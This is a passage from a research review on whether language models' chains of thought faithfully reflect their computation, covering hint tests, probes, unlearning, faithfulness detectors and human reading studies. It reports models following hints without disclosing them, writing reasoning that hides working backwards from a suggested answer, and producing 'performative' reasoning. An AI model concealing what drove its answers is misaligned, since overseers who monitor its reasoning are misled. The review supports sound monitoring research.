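The test identifies a real omission when a model drops the flawed argument without saying so. But both results could be right about the same model, because Han and colleagues measure how openly it deals with an argument it didn't write, while Fu and colleagues measure whether its answer depends on its steps and resists a suggestion.

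Neither study measures disclosure, on which reinforcement learning seems to have a small effect. Young describes Chen and colleagues as finding that disclosure improved modestly and then levelled off. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tracks the training of OLMo-3, whose developers have released its intermediate versions. The final stage, reinforcement learning on correct answers, lowered the share of answers that followed a hint from 15% to 10%. Among the answers that still followed one, it did not significantly change how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

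Two other papers also suggest that rewarding correct answers is not enough. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes extra rewards for steps that affect the answer and that a reader can check. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only the answer led small models to produce more unfaithful steps behind correct answers. It focuses on answering questions from a supplied text, and seems to call a step "unfaithful" when the text doesn't support it. In this report's terms, such a step is unjustified, but the model may still have used it to reach its answer.

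### Does an unmentioned hint matter on hard problems?

Zaman and Srivastava think a chain of thought that omits a hint may only be incomplete. To test this, they sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 attempts was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata tags, extra attempts barely raised the chance.

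The 90% is less reassuring than it seems because a user normally sees only one chain. If each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

A better reply is that a model can copy a suggested letter without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the suggestion. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that when an influence takes more computation than the model can do in a single pass, the model has to write out some of that computation, where a reader can see it. On this view, we can learn little about such cases from models that follow hints on multiple-choice questions without mentioning them.

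In October 2026, Dhoot and colleagues tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, state what influenced their answers. For each model, they chose 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave the letter of a wrong option in a tag. A complex hint gave a rule for computing that letter, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

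The measure was the share of answers that followed the hint without disclosing it, minus the share that chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, it ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, although its complex hint was of a different kind. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

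This is the most relevant evidence on recent commercial models, but it has limitations. Most models rarely followed complex hints, so the experiment contains few cases in which such a hint influenced an answer. Perhaps the models were less willing to use a hint once they had to reason about it. Dhoot and colleagues also don't say whether they had the closed models' full reasoning chains or only summaries. A summary could easily leave out a mention of a hint, which would make GPT-5.5 appear to disclose hints less often than it does.

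They also measured how much the models needed to write to work out various hints, and found that it varied a good deal. Claude Opus 4.8 could usually find the remainder when a multi-digit product is divided by 4 without writing anything, while GPT-5.5 often could not. (The task is easier than it looks, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder.) Even when models could work out a hint without writing, they usually wrote the working down. When a model followed a complex hint, it failed to mention the hint at most 30% of the time, and this held for every model and kind of complex hint. Because the models were often open about hints they could have worked out silently, we shouldn't assume that this openness will survive changes in training.

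*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also examines difficulty, but with a corruption test. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model without reasoning training, on questions it had originally answered correctly.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy, % | Answers wrong after an inserted error, % |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
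| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The kinds of error differed between the sets, but difficulty still mattered when the researchers held the kind of error constant. Changing a number made 3.9% of answers wrong on the school problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. The 40.9% is probably too high, because when people checked a random sample of those cases, they found that 24% of answers had followed the error, while the software had recorded 44%. The 24% is still higher than the rates they found for the two easier sets. A small distilled reasoning model followed inserted errors much less often, at 16.8% on the hardest set, so the result may not carry over fully to current reasoning models.

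Together, these experiments give fairly good reason to expect that a model will use its written steps on a problem it can't solve without them, but they don't show that it will mention everything that shaped those steps. Dhoot and colleagues used graduate-level science questions throughout and made the hint harder to work out. When the hint was simple, GPT-5.5 often followed it without mentioning it.

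A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, but something in the prompt can still influence its answer without appearing in those steps. Suppose a contract has an ambiguous clause, and working out the payment takes a page of arithmetic. A user mentions expecting about $40,000, and the model chooses the interpretation that gives roughly that amount. It may have to write out the arithmetic and use every line of it, but it can choose the interpretation without mentioning the user's expectation. A layered prompt that asks for the interpretation first would at least show which one the model chose. To find out whether the user's figure affected that choice, someone would have to ask for the interpretation again without the figure in the context.

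## What do measurements inside the network show about the written steps?

When a model gives the right answer despite an error in its written steps, tests on text often can't show whether it ignored the faulty step or silently corrected it. Measurements inside the network can help because they show some of the model's intermediate computation.

A network's layers, unlike a prompt's, are successive rounds of arithmetic that every token goes through in a single pass. Each round produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token.

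A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. For the shop sum, they could record a model's activations on thousands of similar problems and train a probe to predict the total the model eventually gives. If the probe could predict $22 from activations recorded before the model wrote "4 × 3 = 12", the network must already have had information about the total.

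But a model might not use everything a probe can find. A probe could also recover that the shopper bought six pieces of fruit, which plays no part in the sum. To show that a model used some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

### Tracing a calculation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others. To check the graph, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model.

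One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is like changing a written 12 to 14 and getting $24, except that the model never wrote the intermediate step.

In response to another prompt, for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. The graph showed two routes working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This account is unfaithful, although each step in it is justified. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating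 explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

The model gave this account after it had answered, so it couldn't have used those steps. A second case is closer to an ordinary chain of thought. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, the model received a harder problem and a request to check a suggested solution. The solution was wrong, but the model's written reasoning supported it, and the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from it. Without the suggestion, the model described using a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

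In the shop sum, a model that worked backwards from a friend's guess of $26 might subtract $10 for the oranges, get 16, and write "4 × 4 = 16". The written steps would go from the price of an apple to the total, although the model had worked in the opposite direction. A corruption test could miss this, because the model might then add the written 16 to the 10. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about the work, compares this backward reasoning to how the model writes rhymes. In some poems, it chose a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it began the line, then wrote the line to end with it.

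We can't tell from these cases how often such mismatches happen. Lindsey and colleagues chose them from their successes and got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also only approximates the original. But the cases show that a model can write steps in one order and compute in another.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes on two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice among four options from an unfinished chain of thought:

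- **Probe:** a classifier predicts the choice from the activations up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers stop the model and make it choose immediately.
- **Monitor:** a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the choice it indicates, if any.

A probe applied to one token at a time did little better than chance. The successful probe learned which tokens to weight more heavily across the whole text.

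On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, well before the monitor could predict the model's choice from the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, none of the three methods predicted R1's choice well at first, and all three improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text went on. A score near zero means that the two rose at about the same rate.

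| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Cox and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models, whose answers were easier to predict in advance on easier questions.

In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the text doesn't show how confident the model already is.

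The later reasoning may still affect the answer, though. A person who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly check it and will sometimes change it. In another example, R1 favoured an answer that was right for an old version of Python. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. Some of the lost 3% may come from the probe's own errors, and some from mistakes that the rest of the reasoning would have corrected.

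The paper also argues that moments when a model backtracks or reconsiders reflect real uncertainty, and that they occur "almost exclusively" in replies where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The figures show a weaker pattern, with such moments making up 4.5% of R1's steps in most MMLU replies and 2.0% in the 215 of 522 replies where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A "wait" in the text is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the model was unsure. These moments also did not consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

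### Removing a step from the network

A model may also store what a step states in its parameters and not need to write it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tested for this by training the model to assign lower probability to the content words of one sentence from a chain of thought. They adjusted only the parameters that seem to store facts, then asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had relied on what the sentence stated.

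The researchers tested this unlearning method on four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changed the answer. Between 22% and 71% of chains were faithful by this measure, depending on the model and the question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this share was higher than the share of answers that changed when the researchers inserted a mistake into the text. Corruption tests may therefore miss some steps that accurately describe what the model relied on, because a model can still use information stored in its parameters when the text is wrong.

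Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, since a model with two routes to an answer may keep it after losing one. But the figures could also be too high, partly because the unlearning changed up to about 5% of answers to unrelated questions. For Mistral 7B on school science questions, the rate was 3.6% for each unlearned sentence. If each sentence in a five-sentence chain has that chance of changing the answer by accident, about 17% of chains would pass by accident (1 − 0.964⁵ ≈ 0.17). The measured figure was 40%, so accident probably doesn't explain most of it.

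A bigger problem is that some sentences state the answer itself. Unlearning "so the answer is B" could easily make the model less likely to choose B, even if the model hadn't used any of the reasoning before that sentence. Excluding such sentences from the count would show how much they affect the result.

The method also can't be used on the problems where written steps are most likely to matter. Zaman and Srivastava note that it applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. It therefore tests whether the text describes knowledge behind the answer, but provides little evidence about whether the model needed to write the text. People's ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer were a poor guide to which sentences mattered (correlation 0.15).

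### Do later steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models depend on their steps up to a certain point in the chain and hardly at all on later steps. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much less the model favoured the right answer.

The researchers take the model's score for the right answer as the next token, subtract its score for the best wrong one, and divide by the typical spread of its scores so that they can compare models. If this margin is L with the original chain and L\* with the corrupted one, their measure is

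NLDD = 100 × (L − L\*) / |L|

A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 gives 75. A rise from 4 to 6 gives −50, meaning the model favoured the right answer more strongly after the corruption.

The table shows the average results on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and on logic puzzles about invented categories (PrOntoQA). All three models got at least 99% of these problems right.

| Model | School arithmetic | Logic puzzles |
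|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed its answers to the logic puzzles and that its written steps were a distraction. But a model that ignored its steps should score close to zero, and Gemma's score of −52.5 means the text affected its preference a good deal. One possible reason is that the inserted errors turned sentences such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus". A negative sentence might push a model towards answering "False", which would help whenever "False" was correct. Separate results for true and false questions would show whether this happened.

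The paper calls the step where corruption has the largest effect the "reasoning horizon". Its detailed results don't support its claim that this step consistently falls 70–85% of the way through the chain.

| Task | Total steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. On the logic puzzles, two of the models depended most on the last step, so there was no later decline. The deletion makes the declines that did occur hard to interpret. An error in step 2 of 8 removes nearly the whole solution, while an error in step 7 leaves six correct steps, which may be enough to finish the problem. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this.

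The measure is also a corruption test with a finer scale, since it uses only the model's output scores. The researchers measured activations separately. In the most striking result, a probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations 82% of the time, although Gemma got none of the bracket problems right. That accuracy of zero may be a scoring error, because the researchers also report an NLDD for Gemma on this task and say they calculated it only from problems Gemma got right. If the accuracy is correct, this would be a clear case of a model having information without using it.

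### How training can lead a model to skip steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong avoided some of these difficulties by training small networks from scratch, which let them control everything the networks learned from. The networks skipped the written step when too many of the steps in their training data contained errors, and the experiments also show how this skipping develops during training.

In one run, 1% of the questions and 10% of the middle steps contained errors. The network first learned to calculate its answer from the written step. Later, it compared the step with the question, and if the two implied different answers, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 possible numbers. By the end, it used the question and ignored the step. The activations differed most between consistent and inconsistent chains during the middle period, so the network seems to have developed an internal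 check before it began to skip the step. In two other runs, where errors were no more common in the steps than in the questions, the network never began to skip the step.

The researchers think networks use the written step at first because doing so is simpler. Finishing from the step takes one operation, while starting from the question takes two. When they made the question harder by adding another operation, it took more errors before the networks began to skip the step. This fits the finding that large models rely on their text more when a problem is hard for them. It also suggests that long training on flawed worked solutions could make a model less faithful, if larger models learn in the same way.

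One of the experiments is less convincing. The researchers changed the task so that some questions had a shortcut, such as multiplying by zero at the end. If the answer stayed the same after they altered a step, they took this as a sign that the network had used the shortcut. But if the remaining calculation is d × 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so a network that followed its steps would also have given the same answer.

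### The Jacobian lens and VERITAS

A probe predicts only what researchers trained it to predict. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead turns the activations at any layer into a list of words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how the lens works.

1. Researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones.
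2. They average this effect over a large amount of ordinary text, which gives a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
3. For a new text, they multiply the activations h by J to estimate what those activations contribute to the last layer.
4. They then apply the model's usual final step, which converts last-layer activations into a probability for each word.

The lens computes softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the lens gave a high probability to "22" while a model was still writing about apples, that would suggest the model was already disposed to write that total. Since J is an average, the estimate could be wrong for any particular text.

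Wang, He and colleagues use the lens in a detector called VERITAS. They divide each chain of thought into five equal parts and record activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. They compare faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question to find words that the lens associates with the faithful ones, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly these words appear at each layer and in each part, and how that changes. A simple classifier then labels the chain faithful or unfaithful.

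The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful chains. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does labelling every chain unfaithful.

| Labelled chains | Activations from Qwen3-4B | Activations from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: algebra | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: logic | 0.719 | 0.688 |
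| FaithCoT-Bench: misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: biomedicine | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS predicts these labels better than the best alternative method, which averaged 0.655 with Qwen and 0.644 with Llama. The margin may be slightly overstated, because the researchers report whichever combination of measurements scored highest.

VERITAS mostly measures how one model processes reasoning that another model wrote. Wang, He and colleagues gave each finished chain to Qwen or Llama and recorded that model's activations as it processed the text. But other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the chains, and their faithfulness is what's in question. The recorded activations can reveal a good deal about the text, but they aren't the computation that produced, for example, GPT-4o-mini's answer.

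### Where the labels come from

A detector's score measures only how well it reproduces its labels. BonaFide, which Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built in 2026, gets its labels from a kind of hint test. In the part used for VERITAS, every question has a hint that points to a wrong answer, and only chains whose final answer follows the hint are included. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint or credits the answer to an invented source. Of the 1,016 chains, 889 count as unfaithful.

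As in other hint tests, the labels measure whether a chain discloses the hint, so a chain that omits it counts as unfaithful even if the model used every step in the chain. Disclosure is also visible in the text, which may be why VERITAS does best on BonaFide even though it records a different model's activations.

The labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* are less closely connected to computation. The paper treats a model's internal reasoning as unobservable, so two experts read each chain and looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common signs were skipped steps (24% of those recorded) and one-sided explanations (20%). The experts first worked separately, then discussed disagreements and dropped any they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, as expected after that process (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect).

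The experts could agree on a label and still be wrong. If two models wrote identical steps for the shop sum but only one used them, the experts would have to give both chains the same label, and one label would be wrong. More than half of the chains they labelled unfaithful had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which are mostly problems with how well the steps justify the answer.

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They distinguish "causal" faithfulness, where the text reflects the computation behind the answer, from "observable" faithfulness, where the text is valid, supported by evidence and consistent with the answer. They aim only for observable faithfulness and test their method on FaithCoT-Bench, which seems the right use for the benchmark. Its creators plan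 to compare their labels with internal measurements. Until someone does, a detector's success on the benchmark is weak evidence that it can identify steps a model didn't use.

A better test would use models whose computation researchers already know. Wang, Alazali and Zhong's networks would be a good start, because the stepwise and skip-step networks can produce identical text. A detector that measures computation should be able to tell them apart better than chance, which a detector that relies on wording could not do.

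### What about layered prompts?

None of these studies of model internals used a layered prompt. The closest is probably Ye and colleagues' experiment, which used solutions with clearly separated steps, but the model didn't have to answer a sub-question or pass a check before moving to the next step.

Researchers could adapt the existing methods to layered prompts quite easily. They could give a model the same problems with an ordinary prompt and a layered one, and use a probe to find how early its final answer becomes predictable in each case. If the layers changed only the format of the text, the answer should become predictable equally early with both prompts. To test whether the model used a particular stage, they could replace the model's internal representation of the written 12 with that of 14, as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, and see whether the total changed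 to $24.

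## Can a reader tell from the text which steps mattered?

Most people who read a chain of thought have only the text. They can't measure the model's activations or rerun the model with a step changed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text is enough to pick out the steps that mattered.

They first needed a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how a step reads. They stop the text just before a step, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in the answer it originally gave. Then they repeat this with the step included. If V is the share before the step and Q the share after it, the step's importance is

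A = Q − V

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the step's "advantage".

The main example is a long response to a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. At step 305, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first check had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second found a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, so its importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Du and colleagues say the two checks look equally important on the page, although the second names a specific place where the error might be.

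Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate. Comparing one set of 50 with another reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more, so the researchers pool neighbouring steps and look for lasting jumps. They call a step consequential if the jump very probably exceeds 0.1 and they can locate it at that one step. Only about 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its long-reasoning mode off were consequential, and a smaller share were with it on.

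A model can use a step that scores zero on this measure. On the shop sum, any recent model would reach $22 from every point in its text, so V and Q are both 1 and every step scores 0, even if the model does add its written 12 and 10. Du and colleagues accept this, and they also derive how A relates to what would have happened if the model had written something else. If the model writes a step with probability π, then writing that step instead of something else changes the chance of a correct answer by A / (1 − π).

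A step may score low just because the model was almost certain to write it. Suppose a weak model writes "4 × 3 = 12" 98% of the time and then always reaches $22, but reaches $22 only half the time when it writes something else. Before the step, V = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, so A is only 0.01. Yet writing the step instead of something else raises the chance of reaching $22 by 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5.

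### Can another model pick out the important steps?

The researchers used four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and asked it to rate how much that step changed the chance of the final answer. They also trained versions of the same models, which they call critics, on the measured results.

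The table shows how well each ranked the consequential steps above the rest, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the importance estimates are noisy. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half.

| Who ranked the steps | Responses | Score | Ceiling |
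|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 | about 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

These figures are for new responses from the datasets used in training. On a separate set of competition problems, the best untrained judge scored 0.080.

The difference between right and wrong answers is even larger for the critics' most confident choices. When the stronger critics flagged just 0.5% of steps, 55–60% of their choices were correct in responses with a wrong answer, close to the ceiling of 61–62%. In responses with a right answer, 8–16% were correct, against a ceiling of 72%. Part of the reason may be that the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot. The higher score on wrong responses may therefore overstate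 how well the critics followed the reasoning.

A larger judge might do better, since the untrained judges improved steadily with size and none was close to the strongest models now available. But the smallest critic did about as well as the largest, which suggests that some of the information isn't in the text. For example, the importance of step 305 depends on how often this model would have found the sign error later anyway, and a reader who doesn't know how the model usually behaves can't learn that from one response.

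### Answers that were likely from the start

Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a right answer throughout each response. For Qwen3-1.7B, this chance was above one half at every step, including the first, in 24% of responses with long reasoning off and 61% with it on. With long reasoning off, the share rose from 25% at 1.7 billion parameters to 39% at 8 billion. The researchers conclude that larger models and long reasoning help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

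That conclusion is too strong, because every continuation includes the rest of the reasoning. A model that can multiply long numbers reliably, but only by writing out the working, will have a high chance of success from the first step but fail if it has to answer at once. Unlike resampling, Boppana and colleagues' forced answers can distinguish a model that still needs the working from one that doesn't. The 61% may also be too high, since the analysis left out the longest 19% of the long-reasoning responses, which were probably on harder problems.

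Resampling gives a clearer result when the prompt contains a hint. The researchers took 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where most readers had answered yes. They added a sentence saying that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as the expert 95% of the time with this sentence and 37% of the time without it. The share of its responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

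In one of these responses, the model debates for several paragraphs whether a man went too far in insulting a colleague who kept making advances to him. Near the end it mentions the expert, then decides that he wasn't in the wrong. Nearly all the continuations had reached that verdict from the first step on, but a reader would naturally think the expert's view had settled a close question. The response would pass a hint test because it discloses the hint, yet it is misleading about how open the question was.

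### Can people see which sentence led to which?

Du and colleagues used only models as readers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave a related task to 80 people, nearly all with degrees. The texts were solutions to school arithmetic problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. In each of 50 questions, participants chose which of four earlier sentences had this effect. They could also see how the later sentence would begin without that earlier one.

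Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and none reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but these popular choices were right only 40% of the time.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started with "So first, maybe I should find ..." instead.

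This example shows why the task was so hard. A participant who sensibly looked for the source of the number got the wrong answer, because the problem already gives the length of a sprint and the model doesn't need the sentence that repeats it. The remark about breaking the problem down does affect what the model writes next, but without it the model might well have mentioned the 60 metres a sentence later. The result is therefore narrower than it sounds, since the test identifies what determined the next sentence, which may have little to do with what determined the answer.

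That kind of reading seems to have misled people. They scored 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's text, which is below chance and suggests that they were drawn to certain wrong options. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text. Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take such text at face value. That seems right for claims about which sentence led to which, at least until someone repeats the test and measures changes in the final answer instead.

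### Do explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation might be useful even if nobody can trace how its steps connect. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging explanations by whether they let a person predict the model's answers to other questions, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Potts later used a similar test as a training reward.

In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Even if the reader's prediction is right, the model could have recalled each fact separately without using the rule.

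Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain is about 15 predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the question a second time.

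The explanation sometimes made a prediction worse. One participant read that a mail carrier's job is less dangerous than some others, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

In the same study, explanations helped model judges much more than people. The stronger of the two model judges gained about 15 points and the weaker about 30. But model judges' yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so the judges are poor substitutes for human readers.

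A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), examined where the models' gains come from. GPT-5-mini had to predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. Seeing a model's chain of thought for the first question raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer added only about 3 to 4. Llama's chain of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and still added 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. So roughly three quarters of the benefit probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. For example, one chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help predict any competent model's answer.

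The remaining quarter could be information about the particular model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that explanations helped predict the behavior of every model tested, and attributes some of the benefit to knowledge that an outside observer lacks. This is modest evidence that explanations convey something true about the models that wrote them, but it doesn't identify the steps a model used.

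### Do clearer layouts help readers find errors?

The layout of the text seems to matter for a different task, finding a false step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The interactive versions coloured the variables and let students move through the solution. The graph version also drew arrows from each value to the results calculated from it.

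| Format | Correctly judged the solution right or wrong, % | Found the exact wrong step, % | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

The first column is weak evidence, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The exact step is much harder to guess, so the rise from 66.1% to 85.2% is more convincing. The differences in time between pairs of formats were not statistically significant. The paper also gives the same test statistic, to two decimal places, for all three outcomes, which is very unlikely to be right.

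The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and the arrows in the graph show how the steps depend on each other arithmetically. For the shop sum, an arrow would run from the 12 to the 22 whether or not the model had added the 12. A student could therefore find every false step this way without learning anything about which steps a model had used.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) has the model itself mark the links between steps. Each step states its goal, its premises and a partial result, with tags that refer back to earlier steps, and users can click on a step to see what it depends on. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. The ratings measure users' opinions of the format, not how many errors they found. The model also writes the tags, so they could be unfaithful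 in the same way as any other step.

### Layered against plain explanations

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) directly compared layered prompts with a plain chain of thought. They showed 50 people explanations that GPT-5 had written in six formats, including Plan-and-Solve, least-to-most and plain chain of thought. They used only the 27 of 140 candidate problems on which all six formats gave the right answer, then inserted a single error into some of the explanations.

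The participants preferred the formats with plans or sub-questions, but they detected and located errors better in the plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct explanations as wrong more often, and they tended to report high trust but little willingness to check.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' results, because the interactive formats displayed the same reasoning more clearly, while Plan-and-Solve and least-to-most prompting change what the model writes. A plan or a list of sub-questions gives the reader more text to check and more places to wrongly suspect an error.

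The trial was small, and the explanations averaged fewer than four steps. Layers may help more with long solutions, where readers can lose track of a plain explanation. The overall comparison may also be slightly unfair to least-to-most. The researchers inserted errors into nine of its explanations but only six of the plain ones. The extra three were on factual questions with much longer passages, which may have made the errors harder to find. Still, the result is a warning against choosing a layered format because users like it. The trial didn't test whether any format helps people identify the steps a model used, and Lim and colleagues say they don't treat the text as a record of the model's computation.

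### Trust and missing steps

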